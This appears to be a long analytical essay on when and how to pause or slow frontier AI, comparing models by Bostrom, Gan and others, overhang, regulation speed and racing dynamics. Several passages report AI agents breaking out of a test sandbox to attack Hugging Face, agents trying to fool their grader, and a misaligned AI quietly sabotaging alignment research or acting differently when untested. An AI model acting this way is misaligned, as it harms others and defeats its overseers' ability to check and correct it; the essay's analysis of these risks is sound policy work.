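In March 2023, an open letter signed by Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, among others, called on AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then because nobody had a good idea of what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of serious deception, cheating or cyberattacks, so researchers had little dangerous behaviour to examine. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

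*AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay from September 2023, supports this with evidence from the years before GPT-3 came out in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study. They worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran a few toy experiments, and the essay calls the results "pretty bad". But during a pause in 2023, researchers would still have had GPT-4, which was a much better subject than anything available before 2020, though much worse than the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

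One reason to want a pause in 2023 was that some slow safety work could start without good models. *We're Not Ready*, published that year, put the chance of transformative AI within a few years at more than 10%. It argued that the world would need far better information security, which could take years to build, and alignment breakthroughs whose timing nobody could predict. A company can learn to protect its models from theft before they are valuable enough to steal, and the long sequential research Soares describes also needs an early start. A six-month pause would have given this work six more months before today's models arrived.

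Amodei's argument therefore counts against pausing in 2023 to run experiments, but not against pausing to build things that take years. However, companies could have started on security in 2023 without stopping any training, and six months is a small part of a job that takes years.

A premature pause can also make a later one harder to get. Bostrom worries that people would decide the first pause had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who takes the risk of human extinction from AI seriously, still calls the 2023 pause letter a mistake. This objection is weaker in late 2026 because AI agents have already attacked another company's servers and supporters of a pause can name specific things they would study.

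Amodei and Lifland both want to slow down now rather than wait for stronger models, but they disagree about how far to go. Amodei, who calls the current period the "most treacherous stretch of the journey," wants to slow down without stopping. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to gain time and partly to show China that the United States is serious about an agreement. If negotiations failed, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

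### Where safety costs the most

Extra time is especially valuable when the safety tax is high, because a developer in a hurry is then most likely to skip the safe route. There is a good argument that the tax will peak in a middle period, when AI is only somewhat smarter than people.

Systems about as capable as people have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe. An escaped system would struggle to build up power. It couldn't easily run a secret lab to improve itself, because frontier research takes an enormous number of chips. A system that hadn't escaped might try to steer its developer's research, but the developer controls the hardware and can watch for that. Fairly modest precautions might be enough at this stage.

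The tax may also be low once the technology is mature. The first designs for a superintelligence might be safe only under constant supervision, but researchers would probably later find designs that need much less. By then they would also have practice aligning systems smarter than themselves, and perhaps a general theory of how to do it.

In the middle period, the systems are already dangerous and the theory is unfinished. AI may also speed up capability research much more than safety research. Before this period, people do most of the work in both fields, so neither can advance much faster than the other. After it, AI can automate nearly any kind of research, and the balance depends on how people divide the computing power. During it, AI may have automated only one of the two fields. That field is likely to be capability research, because computers can score its results more easily, while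 safety research takes more judgment about which directions are safe.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer spends 10% of its research effort on safety and 90% on capabilities, and that this is just enough to stay safe. AI then makes capability research ten times as productive and safety research twice as productive. To keep the same ratio of safety progress to capability progress, the developer now has to spend about 36% of its effort on safety. If AI later makes both kinds of research a hundred times as productive as they were at the start, 10% is enough again.

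A developer that can't go from 10% to 36% while its rivals stay at 10% needs an agreement with them before the tax peaks. AI might help with that too, by making agreements easier to negotiate and check. Work on today's systems is still urgent, because those systems come first and pose their own dangers.

The second half of this argument is shakier than the first because it assumes that AI eventually becomes good at questions of judgment, including philosophical ones about what people would want on reflection. Models have so far improved fastest where answers are easy to check. If that continues until superintelligence, the safety tax could rise in the middle period and stay high.

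### Can AI do the safety research?

Late months would be worth far more than early ones if AI were doing most of the safety research by then. Leike's plan depends on this, as do several AI companies' plans, which Lifland calls "nebulous".

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Boaz Barak describes a simple version of the plan, in which developers build an AI at least as good at AI research as an expert, use it to solve alignment, and only then deploy a safe general-purpose AI. The hope is that making a research assistant safe is easier than making a system safe for every use. Barak expects AI to help safety researchers a great deal, but he doubts that the plan will work, for two reasons.

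Barak first argues that there will be no clear gap between when AI becomes an expert AI researcher and when powerful AI agents are widely used. AI improves unevenly, industries adopt it at different speeds, and many developers in many countries are working on it at once. By the time anyone has a superhuman safety researcher, he expects AI to be deeply embedded in society, including in uses that could do huge harm. Events since then fit this prediction, as companies already sell agents that act on their own, although AI probably can't yet do all of AI research by itself.

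A deliberate pause could create the gap that Barak thinks won't arise naturally. Developers would stop once AI could do good safety research, and use it for that research before building anything stronger. But they couldn't easily withdraw the systems already in use, so a lot of AI would still be running while the research was under way.

Barak's second reason is that he expects AI safety, like computer security, to take many layers of defence rather than one brilliant idea. People have to build much of the infrastructure for those layers in advance. For example, finding software flaws faster is of little use to a company that has no secure way to send updates to its customers' devices. Even known fixes spread slowly, so an AI researcher could find better methods much faster without getting them installed any sooner. Researchers had found weaknesses in MD5, a method of making digital fingerprints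 of files, by 1996, and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems were still using it in 2020.

He would therefore always give safety work a fixed and sufficiently large share of computing power rather than save it for the end. In Gan's simulations, too, most of the benefit came from giving safety a larger share.

An AI system with the wrong goals might also do the research badly. It could do this on purpose, for example by recommending a training method that leaves its own goals in place, or without intending to, if training had taught it to produce work that scores well instead of work that is correct. The agents in the OpenAI incident spent days trying to fool the program that graded them. A capable AI alignment researcher with the same habit would produce papers that were convincing whether or not they were correct.

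Bad proposals from an AI would do more harm in safety research than in capability research. A bad method for making models more capable is easy to notice because the next model scores poorly, whereas a model aligned with a bad method may behave well until it is powerful enough to do otherwise. People would have to spend part of any late pause, perhaps most of it, checking the AI's work.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

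One argument people make against slowing down, according to AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, is that safety work goes best just before dangerous AI exists. On that view, the best strategy might be to get as close as possible to dangerous AI and then stop.

Bostrom models a version of this idea numerically. He considers AGI, meaning AI that can do roughly everything people can, and doesn't draw a precise line between AGI and superintelligence. In many of the cases he models, the best strategy, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

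The result comes from Bostrom's assumptions about safety research. Until AGI exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors, and they don't know which design will matter. Once they have AGI, they can run it under controlled conditions, test how it fails and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects fast progress that soon slows as the easier problems run out. In one of his eight scenarios, AGI is five years away, and each year of research before then removes 10% of the remaining risk. Once AGI exists, research removes the remaining risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 10% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on.

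At these rates, the first 3.6 months of research with the real system remove about 30% of the remaining risk, which would take nearly three and a half years of research beforehand. The table shows how long the pause after reaching AGI would be in Bostrom's model for this scenario. The risks in the second and fourth columns are new calculations from his rates.

| Risk if AGI launched today | Risk when AGI is ready, in five years | Best pause before launch | Risk at launch |
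|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.0% | 1.5 months | 2.5% |
| 20% | 11.8% | 3.6 months | 8.2% |
| 50% | 29.5% | 1.3 years | 15.4% |
| 80% | 47.2% | 3.0 years | 20.6% |

The pauses of 3.6 months and 1.3 years each end exactly when a period of fast progress ends. If research were as productive before AGI as after it, there would be no particular reason to end the pauses then.

"Slow to berth" is advice about safety, but "swift to harbor" comes largely from Bostrom's choice to consider only the interests of people alive today. Many of them will die of age or disease while they wait for the medicine a superintelligence could develop. When AGI's arrival date can also be chosen in his model, the best choice by that standard is often to hurry. In the 20% row, it is to have AGI ready immediately instead of in five years, and then pause for 1.3 years. This moves the launch four years earlier but raises the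 risk from 8.2% to 10.5%. Someone who cared only about avoiding catastrophe would keep the five years and also pause for longer at the end.

A fixed pause also can't be adjusted as people learn more. Bostrom models a case in which nobody knows at first how dangerous the system is, and researchers run a new safety test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. In the five-year scenario, the average wait rises from 1.5 years to 3.0 and the average risk at launch falls from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another scenario, testing shortens the wait by two years and raises the risk slightly, because good results lead to an earlier launch. Testing helps only if the people in charge act on bad results and the system behaves the same way when it isn't being tested.

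Bostrom's strategy also depends on AGI being safe to study before launch. His model treats loss of control as a risk only once people launch AGI. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test that was supposed to isolate them. Bostrom does consider that the world could become more dangerous once AGI is close, for example through new bioweapons or a war over the technology. Doubling the background death rate during the pause shortens the best pause in the 80% row from 3.0 years to 1.3.

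A developer that wants to stop just short of the danger also has to know where it begins. METR already has trouble finding tasks hard enough to show what the best models can't do, so the developer could go too far without noticing.

### What a late pause cannot undo

Gan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In his model, the lab keeps running its current model while it waits, and the danger of doing so climbs steeply during the takeoff. The value of a short extra wait is:

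value of a month = (hazard still ahead × monthly safety progress) − monthly hazard of the current model

As the takeoff goes on, the hazard still ahead shrinks, so there is less of it for new knowledge to reduce, while the hazard of the current model grows. The table gives both parts of the formula for a lab that develops at full speed and keeps its usual share of computing power in safety research. The last two rows are new calculations from Gan's formulas.

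| When the lab pauses | Hazard removed by a month of research | Hazard added by a month of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the takeoff | 0.119 | 0.002 |
| Month 15, halfway up the capability scale | 0.090 | 0.053 |
| Month 17, one month before the end | 0.057 | 0.183 |

Waiting another month stops being worthwhile just before month 16. If the lab moves its capability researchers' computing power into safety, it learns about twice as fast, but waiting then remains worthwhile only until month 16.7.

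Gan then allows for Bostrom's point that later research may be better. He considers a 12-month pause in which the lab moves that computing power to safety, then follows its original schedule a year late. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff, the best time to start the pause is still the very beginning. If instead half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by the end, the best time moves only to month 2, with a negligible gain over starting immediately. With both changes, the best time is month 9. Pausing then cuts the risk from 75% to 27%, only slightly better than the 30% from pausing immediately.

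Bostrom gets a different answer from Gan partly because he assumes that safety research speeds up much more when AGI arrives. In his five-year scenario, safety progress by Gan's measure is about eleven times as fast just after AGI arrives as before, compared with three times as fast in Gan's most favourable case. The other reason is that Gan attributes the danger of waiting to the AI itself, while Bostrom attributes it mostly to other causes of death. Nobody has measured the speedup or the danger of waiting. The OpenAI incident is some evidence for Gan's assumption about the danger, since it shows that a system can do damage before anyone launches it.

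A commitment to keep risk below a set limit makes a late pause harder still. Suppose a government wants to keep the hazard below 15% a month, a much looser limit than the one in Gan's main example. Under the assumptions that make month 9 the best start, only pauses that begin between months 13.5 and 15.8 stay within the limit. If the lab pauses earlier, a year of research doesn't protect the final models well enough. If it pauses later, the hazard has already passed 15%.

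Gan's preference for an early pause is closer to Amodei's view than it seems. Gan's model starts when AI fully automates software engineering. AI already writes most of Anthropic's code, so a pause "at the start" would begin soon, with models far more useful to study than those of 2023. Both arguments favour acting around the beginning of the takeoff, while Bostrom's favours pausing near its end.

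### Overhang

An early pause could still lose its advantage if AI progress catches up afterwards. This problem, known as overhang, can arise even if everyone obeys the rules.

Suppose developers normally quadruple the computing power they use for training each year, and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as effective. The frontier then advances twelvefold a year. If developers release three models in that time, each is about 2.3 times as far along as the one before, and safety researchers can examine each one in turn. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

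Suppose governments forbid developers to train larger models for a year. Factories keep making chips, and researchers keep improving algorithms on small models. When the ban ends, a developer can use a year's worth of new chips and ideas at once, so its next model is twelve times as far along as the last, and it skips the two models it would have built in between. If it catches up completely, superintelligence arrives on the original date, and safety researchers have spent the year studying old models instead of the two that were skipped. A pause like this could be worse than none, unless researchers produced something useful that year that didn't depend on newer models.

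The jump will be this large only if chips and ideas pile up, the limits end suddenly, and a shortage of chips and ideas had been holding progress back. In Gan's model, the third condition holds only in part, because quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed of research. After a year's pause at the start, the lab in his model gets through the takeoff in about 11 months instead of 18, and crosses the more dangerous upper half of the capability scale in about 2.1 months instead of 2.9.

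In Gan's model, this rush makes even a pause without any learning worthwhile if it begins before about month 13. This result depends on his assumption that a step in capability is equally dangerous at any speed. A faster step would probably be more dangerous, because researchers would have less time to check each model before the next, and the public would have less experience with weaker systems to learn from.

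Governments could shrink the jump by limiting the supply of new chips as well as their use. In the example, stopping all growth in computing power would cut the jump from twelvefold to threefold. Only a halt to research on algorithms would remove the rest, and that is much harder to enforce because ideas aren't physical objects and a small team can test them on a few machines.

It would be easier to let chips accumulate during the pause and control how developers use them afterwards. Under Gan's "learn, then replay" plan, capability research gets a smaller share of the chips after the pause, so that the lab advances no faster than it would have without a pause. A one-year pause followed by this speed limit would preserve the full year of delay.

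Overhang is also a reason not to make a pause too long. Bostrom describes an extreme case in which a pause lasts until hardware and algorithms are so good that people can run dangerous models on ordinary consumer computers. Governments would then have little hope of enforcing any limit, because they would have to monitor everyone with a laptop instead of inspecting a few hundred large data centres.

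## How much time does society need outside the laboratory?

Even if developers learned to align superintelligence before they built it, governments, companies and the public would still have to decide who may use it and protect themselves from people who misuse it. Much of that work depends on slow processes such as elections, budgets and court cases, so it can fall behind AI progress even if safety research keeps up.

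### A century in a decade

In a 2025 essay for Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine the last hundred years of invention squeezed into the ten years after 1925. In their scenario, physicists discover nuclear fission in 1926, and the first atomic bomb test follows about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a course chosen within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

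If AI sped up technological progress, people would have less time to respond to each change, because they would still think, argue and learn at their old speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century of ordinary technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the usual pace, a US president would face forty years of new technology in a single term.

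Their argument starts with how much faster AI research effort is growing than human research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year, because each unit of computing power does about ten times as much work as it did a year earlier and companies have about 2.5 times as much computing power. They calculate that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold to produce a century of progress in a decade, allowing for discoveries getting harder to make. In their cautious scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year once AI matches human researchers, or about ten-million-fold in ten years.

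Laboratory experiments and factories can't speed up tenfold. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that average progress across fields could still reach a century's worth in a decade if mathematics, computer science and simulation went fast enough. This supports their forecast of rapid progress more than their warning about institutions, because a century of progress in pure mathematics would require few new laws. Governments would struggle most with new weapons, drugs and robots. These depend more on physical experiments, so institutions might have more time than "a century in a decade" implies.

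One of their suggestions for gaining time is to start the acceleration sooner, so that fewer algorithms are left to discover when AI takes over the research. But starting sooner takes away calm years that governments could have used to prepare.

### What cannot wait for aligned AI

Even if alignment succeeds, society needs to prepare for some other problems in advance. Some will arise before superintelligence can help, and some opportunities to deal with later ones will already have closed. A sceptic could object that only alignment matters, because if it fails, AI takes over and no other preparation counts, and if it succeeds, people can ask the aligned superintelligence to solve everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this argument for some problems. For example, they see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which will probably arrive late.

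A seizure of power by humans belongs to the first group. Dictators today depend on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. An army of drones and robots that always obeys would remove that check. The AI needed for a coup could be much weaker than superintelligence, since the people attempting it would start with money, positions of authority and perhaps an army. A later superintelligence couldn't restore the balance, because the same people would control it.

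Rules against a tiny group taking complete control of the government are easier to agree on early, while almost everyone in the United States would oppose such a takeover. Once it becomes clear who stands to gain from AI, those people will have a reason to resist new limits and more power to do so. The same applies between countries. If the United States and China each had an even chance of getting to superintelligence first, both might prefer a guaranteed share of the benefits to a gamble for all of them. Once one of them had won, it would no longer have that reason to share. The winner would still be tempted to break an agreement signed early, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very hard.

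Outer space is their other example of a closing window. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, and many scarce materials are far more abundant on asteroids and other planets. A country that built self-expanding industry there first could dominate all others without attacking anyone. The last major space agreement has stood almost unchanged for nearly sixty years, and Forethought expects important new ones by around 2027. Negotiators could include a rule that takes effect only when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. A government that thinks this will never happen would lose little by agreeing. Still, the old treaty has lasted partly because nobody could profitably mine an asteroid, so its long life is weak evidence of how well a treaty would hold during a rush for resources.

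This kind of preparation is worth much less to someone who expects alignment to fail. If the chance of an AI takeover is 10%, a fair agreement on space matters in up to 90% of futures. If the chance is 90%, as MIRI's leaders believe, it matters in at most 10%, and the people negotiating it might do more good by trying to stop superintelligence from being built. Preparing for human power grabs is a partial exception, because they could happen before any AI is able to take over.

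### How long laws take

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He writes that AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years Congress can take to act. He wants a regulator for frontier AI modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with outside testing and the power to block a release.

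The FAA is an example of the delay. It began work two and a half years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in June 1956, killing 128 people. If the length of the tasks AI can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow about 180-fold in that time.

| Event | Law signed | Rule in force | Time from event to rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Canyon collision, June 1956 | August 1958 | FAA begins work, December 1958 | 2 years 6 months |
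| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | November 2001 | Federal staff screen passengers at all commercial airports, November 2002 | 1 year 2 months |
| Collapse of Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | July 2010 | Most limits on banks trading for their own profit, July 2015 | 6 years 10 months |
| Colgan Air crash near Buffalo, February 2009 | August 2010 | Airline co-pilots need far more flying experience, July 2013 | 4 years 5 months |

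These are famous cases in which the government acted, so they probably make lawmaking look faster than it usually is. In the two slowest cases, Congress passed the law within two years, and regulators took three to five more years to put the rule into force.

Governments can spend money much faster than they can write rules. In 2008, Congress approved a $700 billion rescue of the banks 18 days after Lehman Brothers failed. It helped that Treasury officials had already drafted an emergency plan that April.

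AI laws have moved at a similar pace without a disaster to prompt them. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added such rules during negotiations, and the first of these took effect in August 2025. California legislators introduced a bill on catastrophic AI risks in February 2024, but the governor vetoed it. A milder law requiring large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents took effect in January 2026.

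Part of the delay comes from not knowing what to regulate. Amodei describes the Collingridge dilemma, in which people can't foresee a technology's effects early on and can't easily control them by the time they are clear. He says some requirements in Anthropic's voluntary safety policy took up most of the compliance work but turned out to matter very little, while the policy left out some of the biggest risks. Anthropic could rewrite its policy, but a legislature can't correct a law as easily. That is why Anthropic supported only disclosure rules in 2025, and why Amodei thinks stronger ones make sense now that the risks are visible. However, he runs one of the companies the rules would cover, and disclosure was also the cheaper option for it.

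Lawmakers would therefore benefit most from extra time before superintelligence if they spent it on measures that are useful whatever the danger turns out to be. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose giving the US government's centre for testing AI at least $84 million a year and letting it place staff inside AI companies. They also want the centre to decide in advance what level of automated research is too dangerous and what should happen when a company reaches it. Even by some optimistic counts, only about 50 people worldwide work on technology for checking how other countries use their AI chips. A government that waited for a crisis before hiring such people would have nobody to enforce its decisions.

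### Adaptation buffers

Defenders get advance warning of some dangers because the most capable developers reach a dangerous ability before everyone else does. Helen Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this lead time an adaptation buffer. It begins when a frontier model gains an ability, such as helping a novice break into a power grid, and ends when models that anyone can run have it too.

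The buffer ends because the cost of reaching any given level of AI ability falls quickly, even though each year's best model costs more to train than the last. Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, asks readers to imagine that making a nuclear weapon took less uranium every year. At first inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Trying to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists permanently would become similarly invasive, and less and less effective.

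She would use the buffer to prepare instead. Operators of power and water systems could learn what attacks to expect, and software makers could build the newest models into defensive tools before attackers get equivalents. Governments could prepare for engineered diseases by requiring companies that make DNA to screen their orders and by stockpiling protective equipment. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had made a similar case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), arguing that restrictions on AI become less feasible as more developers can build it, and that they also block useful applications.

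Claude Mythos Preview shows how short a buffer can be. It appeared in April 2026, and Amodei wrote that June that it had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". In October, Epoch AI estimated that models anyone can download were six to seven months behind the best closed models at cybersecurity. If that lag applies to Mythos Preview, equivalent models would become freely available in October or November 2026. Amodei's June proposal for mandatory testing would then have left four or five months to act, far less than any rule in the table took.

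Software companies can find and fix many flaws in six months, but their customers still have to install the fixes. A hospital may first need to test an update on its medical equipment, or may have no one responsible for installing it. Well-staffed technology companies could do a lot during the buffer for this one model, but it was too short to train the staff of every hospital and water utility.

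Defenders can start preparing before the ability appears. If evaluators had been able to give a clear warning in October 2025, the time for preparation would have doubled to about a year without anyone slowing AI development. Toner thinks such a warning had already come for known biological threats by early 2025, when OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create them.

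Delaying the public release of model weights lengthens the buffer between when leading developers reach an ability and when freely available models do, but slowing the leading developers may not. Suppose the leaders would reach an ability in January 2027 and freely available models would reach it in July. If only the leaders slow down, by six months, both get there in July and the buffer disappears. In practice, developers of freely available models would probably slow down too, because they learn from the leaders' models. But a slowdown that applies only to the leaders still gives society less extra time than it gives the leaders' own safety researchers.

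Toner doesn't expect buffers to be enough if several new threats arrive within a few years, and she is much less hopeful that they would help against superintelligence itself. With misuse, the frontier developer has the dangerous ability first and everyone else can prepare, but there is no buffer if the frontier model escapes human control.

### Will society have decades?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument that society has plenty of time. They argue that AI is a technology like electricity or the internet and will transform the economy over decades. They consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea.

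Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of a method from its effects on the world. After researchers invent a method, companies have to turn it into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. Each stage limits how quickly the method can spread. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, yet it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. They have also studied AI tools for predicting sepsis in hospitals. Prospect reports that these tools often fail in real use. Safety-critical work is slow to change for good reasons, and sometimes for bad ones. American air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the last century, although its drawbacks are obvious.

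Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) says that AI's effects will be gradual "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". AI that improved its own design still couldn't rewrite a hospital's procedures or pass a law. On their account, harm and benefit come when people deploy AI, which gives society many chances to intervene. They also argue that keeping AI under control doesn't look especially hard or require a scientific breakthrough. If they are right, drastic limits on AI would themselves do damage, for instance by concentrating it in a few companies.

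Economic data from 2026 mostly supports them. The journalist Derek Thompson disagrees with them about the risks, but in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) he accepted their view of jobs. US unemployment was below 5%, economic growth was ordinary, and even some occupations that seemed easy to automate were still growing.

The evidence on safety supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view much less. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so they did harm before anyone had deployed them. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that ordinary security work might have contained those agents, but OpenAI, a leading developer, had not done enough of it. The speed limits on adoption are also weak inside AI companies, where the inventor and the user are the same organisation. At Anthropic, for example, Claude already writes most of the code. Capability research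 can speed up a great deal even if only a handful of such companies adopt AI quickly, however long hospitals take to adopt it.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) acknowledges, in a reply to Thompson, that attackers can move quickly too. A criminal doesn't need to retrain a workforce before using a new model. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about misuse therefore rests on whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do. They point out that free programs for finding software flaws have been "superhuman" for years. Those programs became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. But they concede that the early internet went through a period when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk this time.

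Their position on self-improving AI has also changed. In 2025 they said their framework would hold even if AI began improving itself. By July 2026 Narayanan, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, was defending it as correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He wasn't very worried about that possibility, but people who worry about superintelligence expect such a break, perhaps in 2027.

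The latest reply is Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), which announced a new research organisation in November. They now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and say that institutions need "serious reforms" to keep doing their job. They still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the effects of AI. They also doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research, because expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers they had the best agents write. This result is evidence about the agents of 2026, and they plan to repeat the test as models improve.

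Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they criticise people who treat it as the main way to keep society safe. They would give priority to resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that governments have neglected resilience because it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. The US federal government is bad at all of these, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies with a single order. An extra year would help hospitals and power grids only if somebody paid for the work of making them more resilient. OpenAI's superalignment team never received the computing power it had been promised, and a public resilience programme could also fail because promised resources never arrive.

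## How does competition use up the time available?

Competing developers may go fast even if all of them would prefer a slower pace. After Amodei called in September 2026 for slowing frontier AI development, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). But each of them still has to worry that the others will press ahead if his company slows down. Several economic models describe this problem, and one of the earliest is simple enough to work through by hand.

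### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a competition between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. Only the winner's safety level affects the risk of disaster. If it is 0.7, there is a 30% chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster for everyone.

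Suppose there are two teams, the maximum skill is 1, and each team thinks its rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. Neither team knows how skilled anyone is. Both start with a safety of 0.9, so the risk of disaster is 10% and each has an even chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. A win is worth 0.9 to it, so it gains 0.009. It also loses 0.005, because its AI is slightly more dangerous in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain is larger than the loss, so both teams keep cutting until safety reaches 0.5, where the gain and the loss are both 0.005.

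The risk of disaster is now 50%, and neither team is any more likely to win, because both made the same cuts. Each now has a 25% chance of building a working AI, compared with 45% at a safety of 0.9.

In general, when nobody knows anyone's skill, safety settles at the maximum skill divided by (number of teams × enmity), or at 1 if that is lower. Enmity is 1 if a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster and 0 if it doesn't mind who succeeds. Halving the enmity in the example would eliminate the risk. The table gives the risk of disaster at an enmity of 1, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas. The higher the maximum skill, the more skill matters relative to cutting corners.

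| Teams | Maximum skill | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

Five teams are more dangerous than two in all of these cases. When nobody knows anyone's skill, for example, a team with four rivals would win only a fifth of the time, so it has less to lose by making its AI more dangerous. But when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, five teams are safer than two. At a maximum skill of 10, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only unskilled teams take risks and an unskilled team rarely beats four others.

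More surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own skill or each other's. A team that learns it is weak realizes it can win only by cutting safety. If everyone knows everyone's skill, the size of the leader's lead limits how careful it can be. At an enmity of 1, a leader whose skill is 0.3 above its nearest rival's chooses a safety of 0.3, because if it chose any more, the rival could gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking it.

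These results depend on each team choosing its level of safety once, without being able to respond to the others. They also assume that the winner takes everything and that the only way to go faster is to be less safe. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) is less pessimistic about rivals knowing more about each other. It finds that this information has two opposing effects on risk, partly because states may discover that they are far apart. It also finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small advantage is enough to win.

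### What the models of 2026 add

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share into speed. Past a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect building AGI to do them more harm than good on average. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a disaster that another firm caused, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why some company leaders warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while spending billions on development.

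The models differ on how the number of competitors affects the danger. In an earlier model by one of the same economists, Polborn (2025), the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes all of them less reckless. In most of the other models, more competitors increase the danger, but it would be risky to base a merger policy on that result.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates how many months competition uses up. In its model, three labs go through the takeoff described earlier. Each chooses how much of its computing power to use for capability research, while safety research stays at 5%. Labs that arrive earlier are more likely to win a commercial prize, which makes up half of what the labs stand to gain. A one-year head start raises a lab's chance of winning from 33% to 55%. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three,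 but each lab counts only its own loss.

| Who sets the pace | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five competing labs | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three competing labs | 18 months | 75% |
| Two competing labs | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs, with no prize for speed | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule is the pace that would be most profitable for the three labs together, so by their own standards they lose 51 months to competition. Acting together, they would accept another month of delay if it lowered the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025. A lab competing with two others would accept it only if the reduction were at least 0.083, or 33 times as large, and most of that difference comes from the prize.

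These figures depend on how much speed helps a lab win, which Gan didn't measure. He assumed that competing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research and chose the strength of the prize to match. The 69 months also leave out what labs earn from customers along the way and what the public would gain from having better AI sooner. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, so competition accounts for 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69.

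One careful lab can't recover much of the lost time. If a single lab adopts the pace of the common rule, the other two cut capability research from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This reduction is about a quarter of what the rule achieves when it applies to all three labs. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also expect rivals to slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to caution. But in Gan's model, rivals may speed up in response to a small slowdown if the prize is small compared with what every surviving lab keeps.

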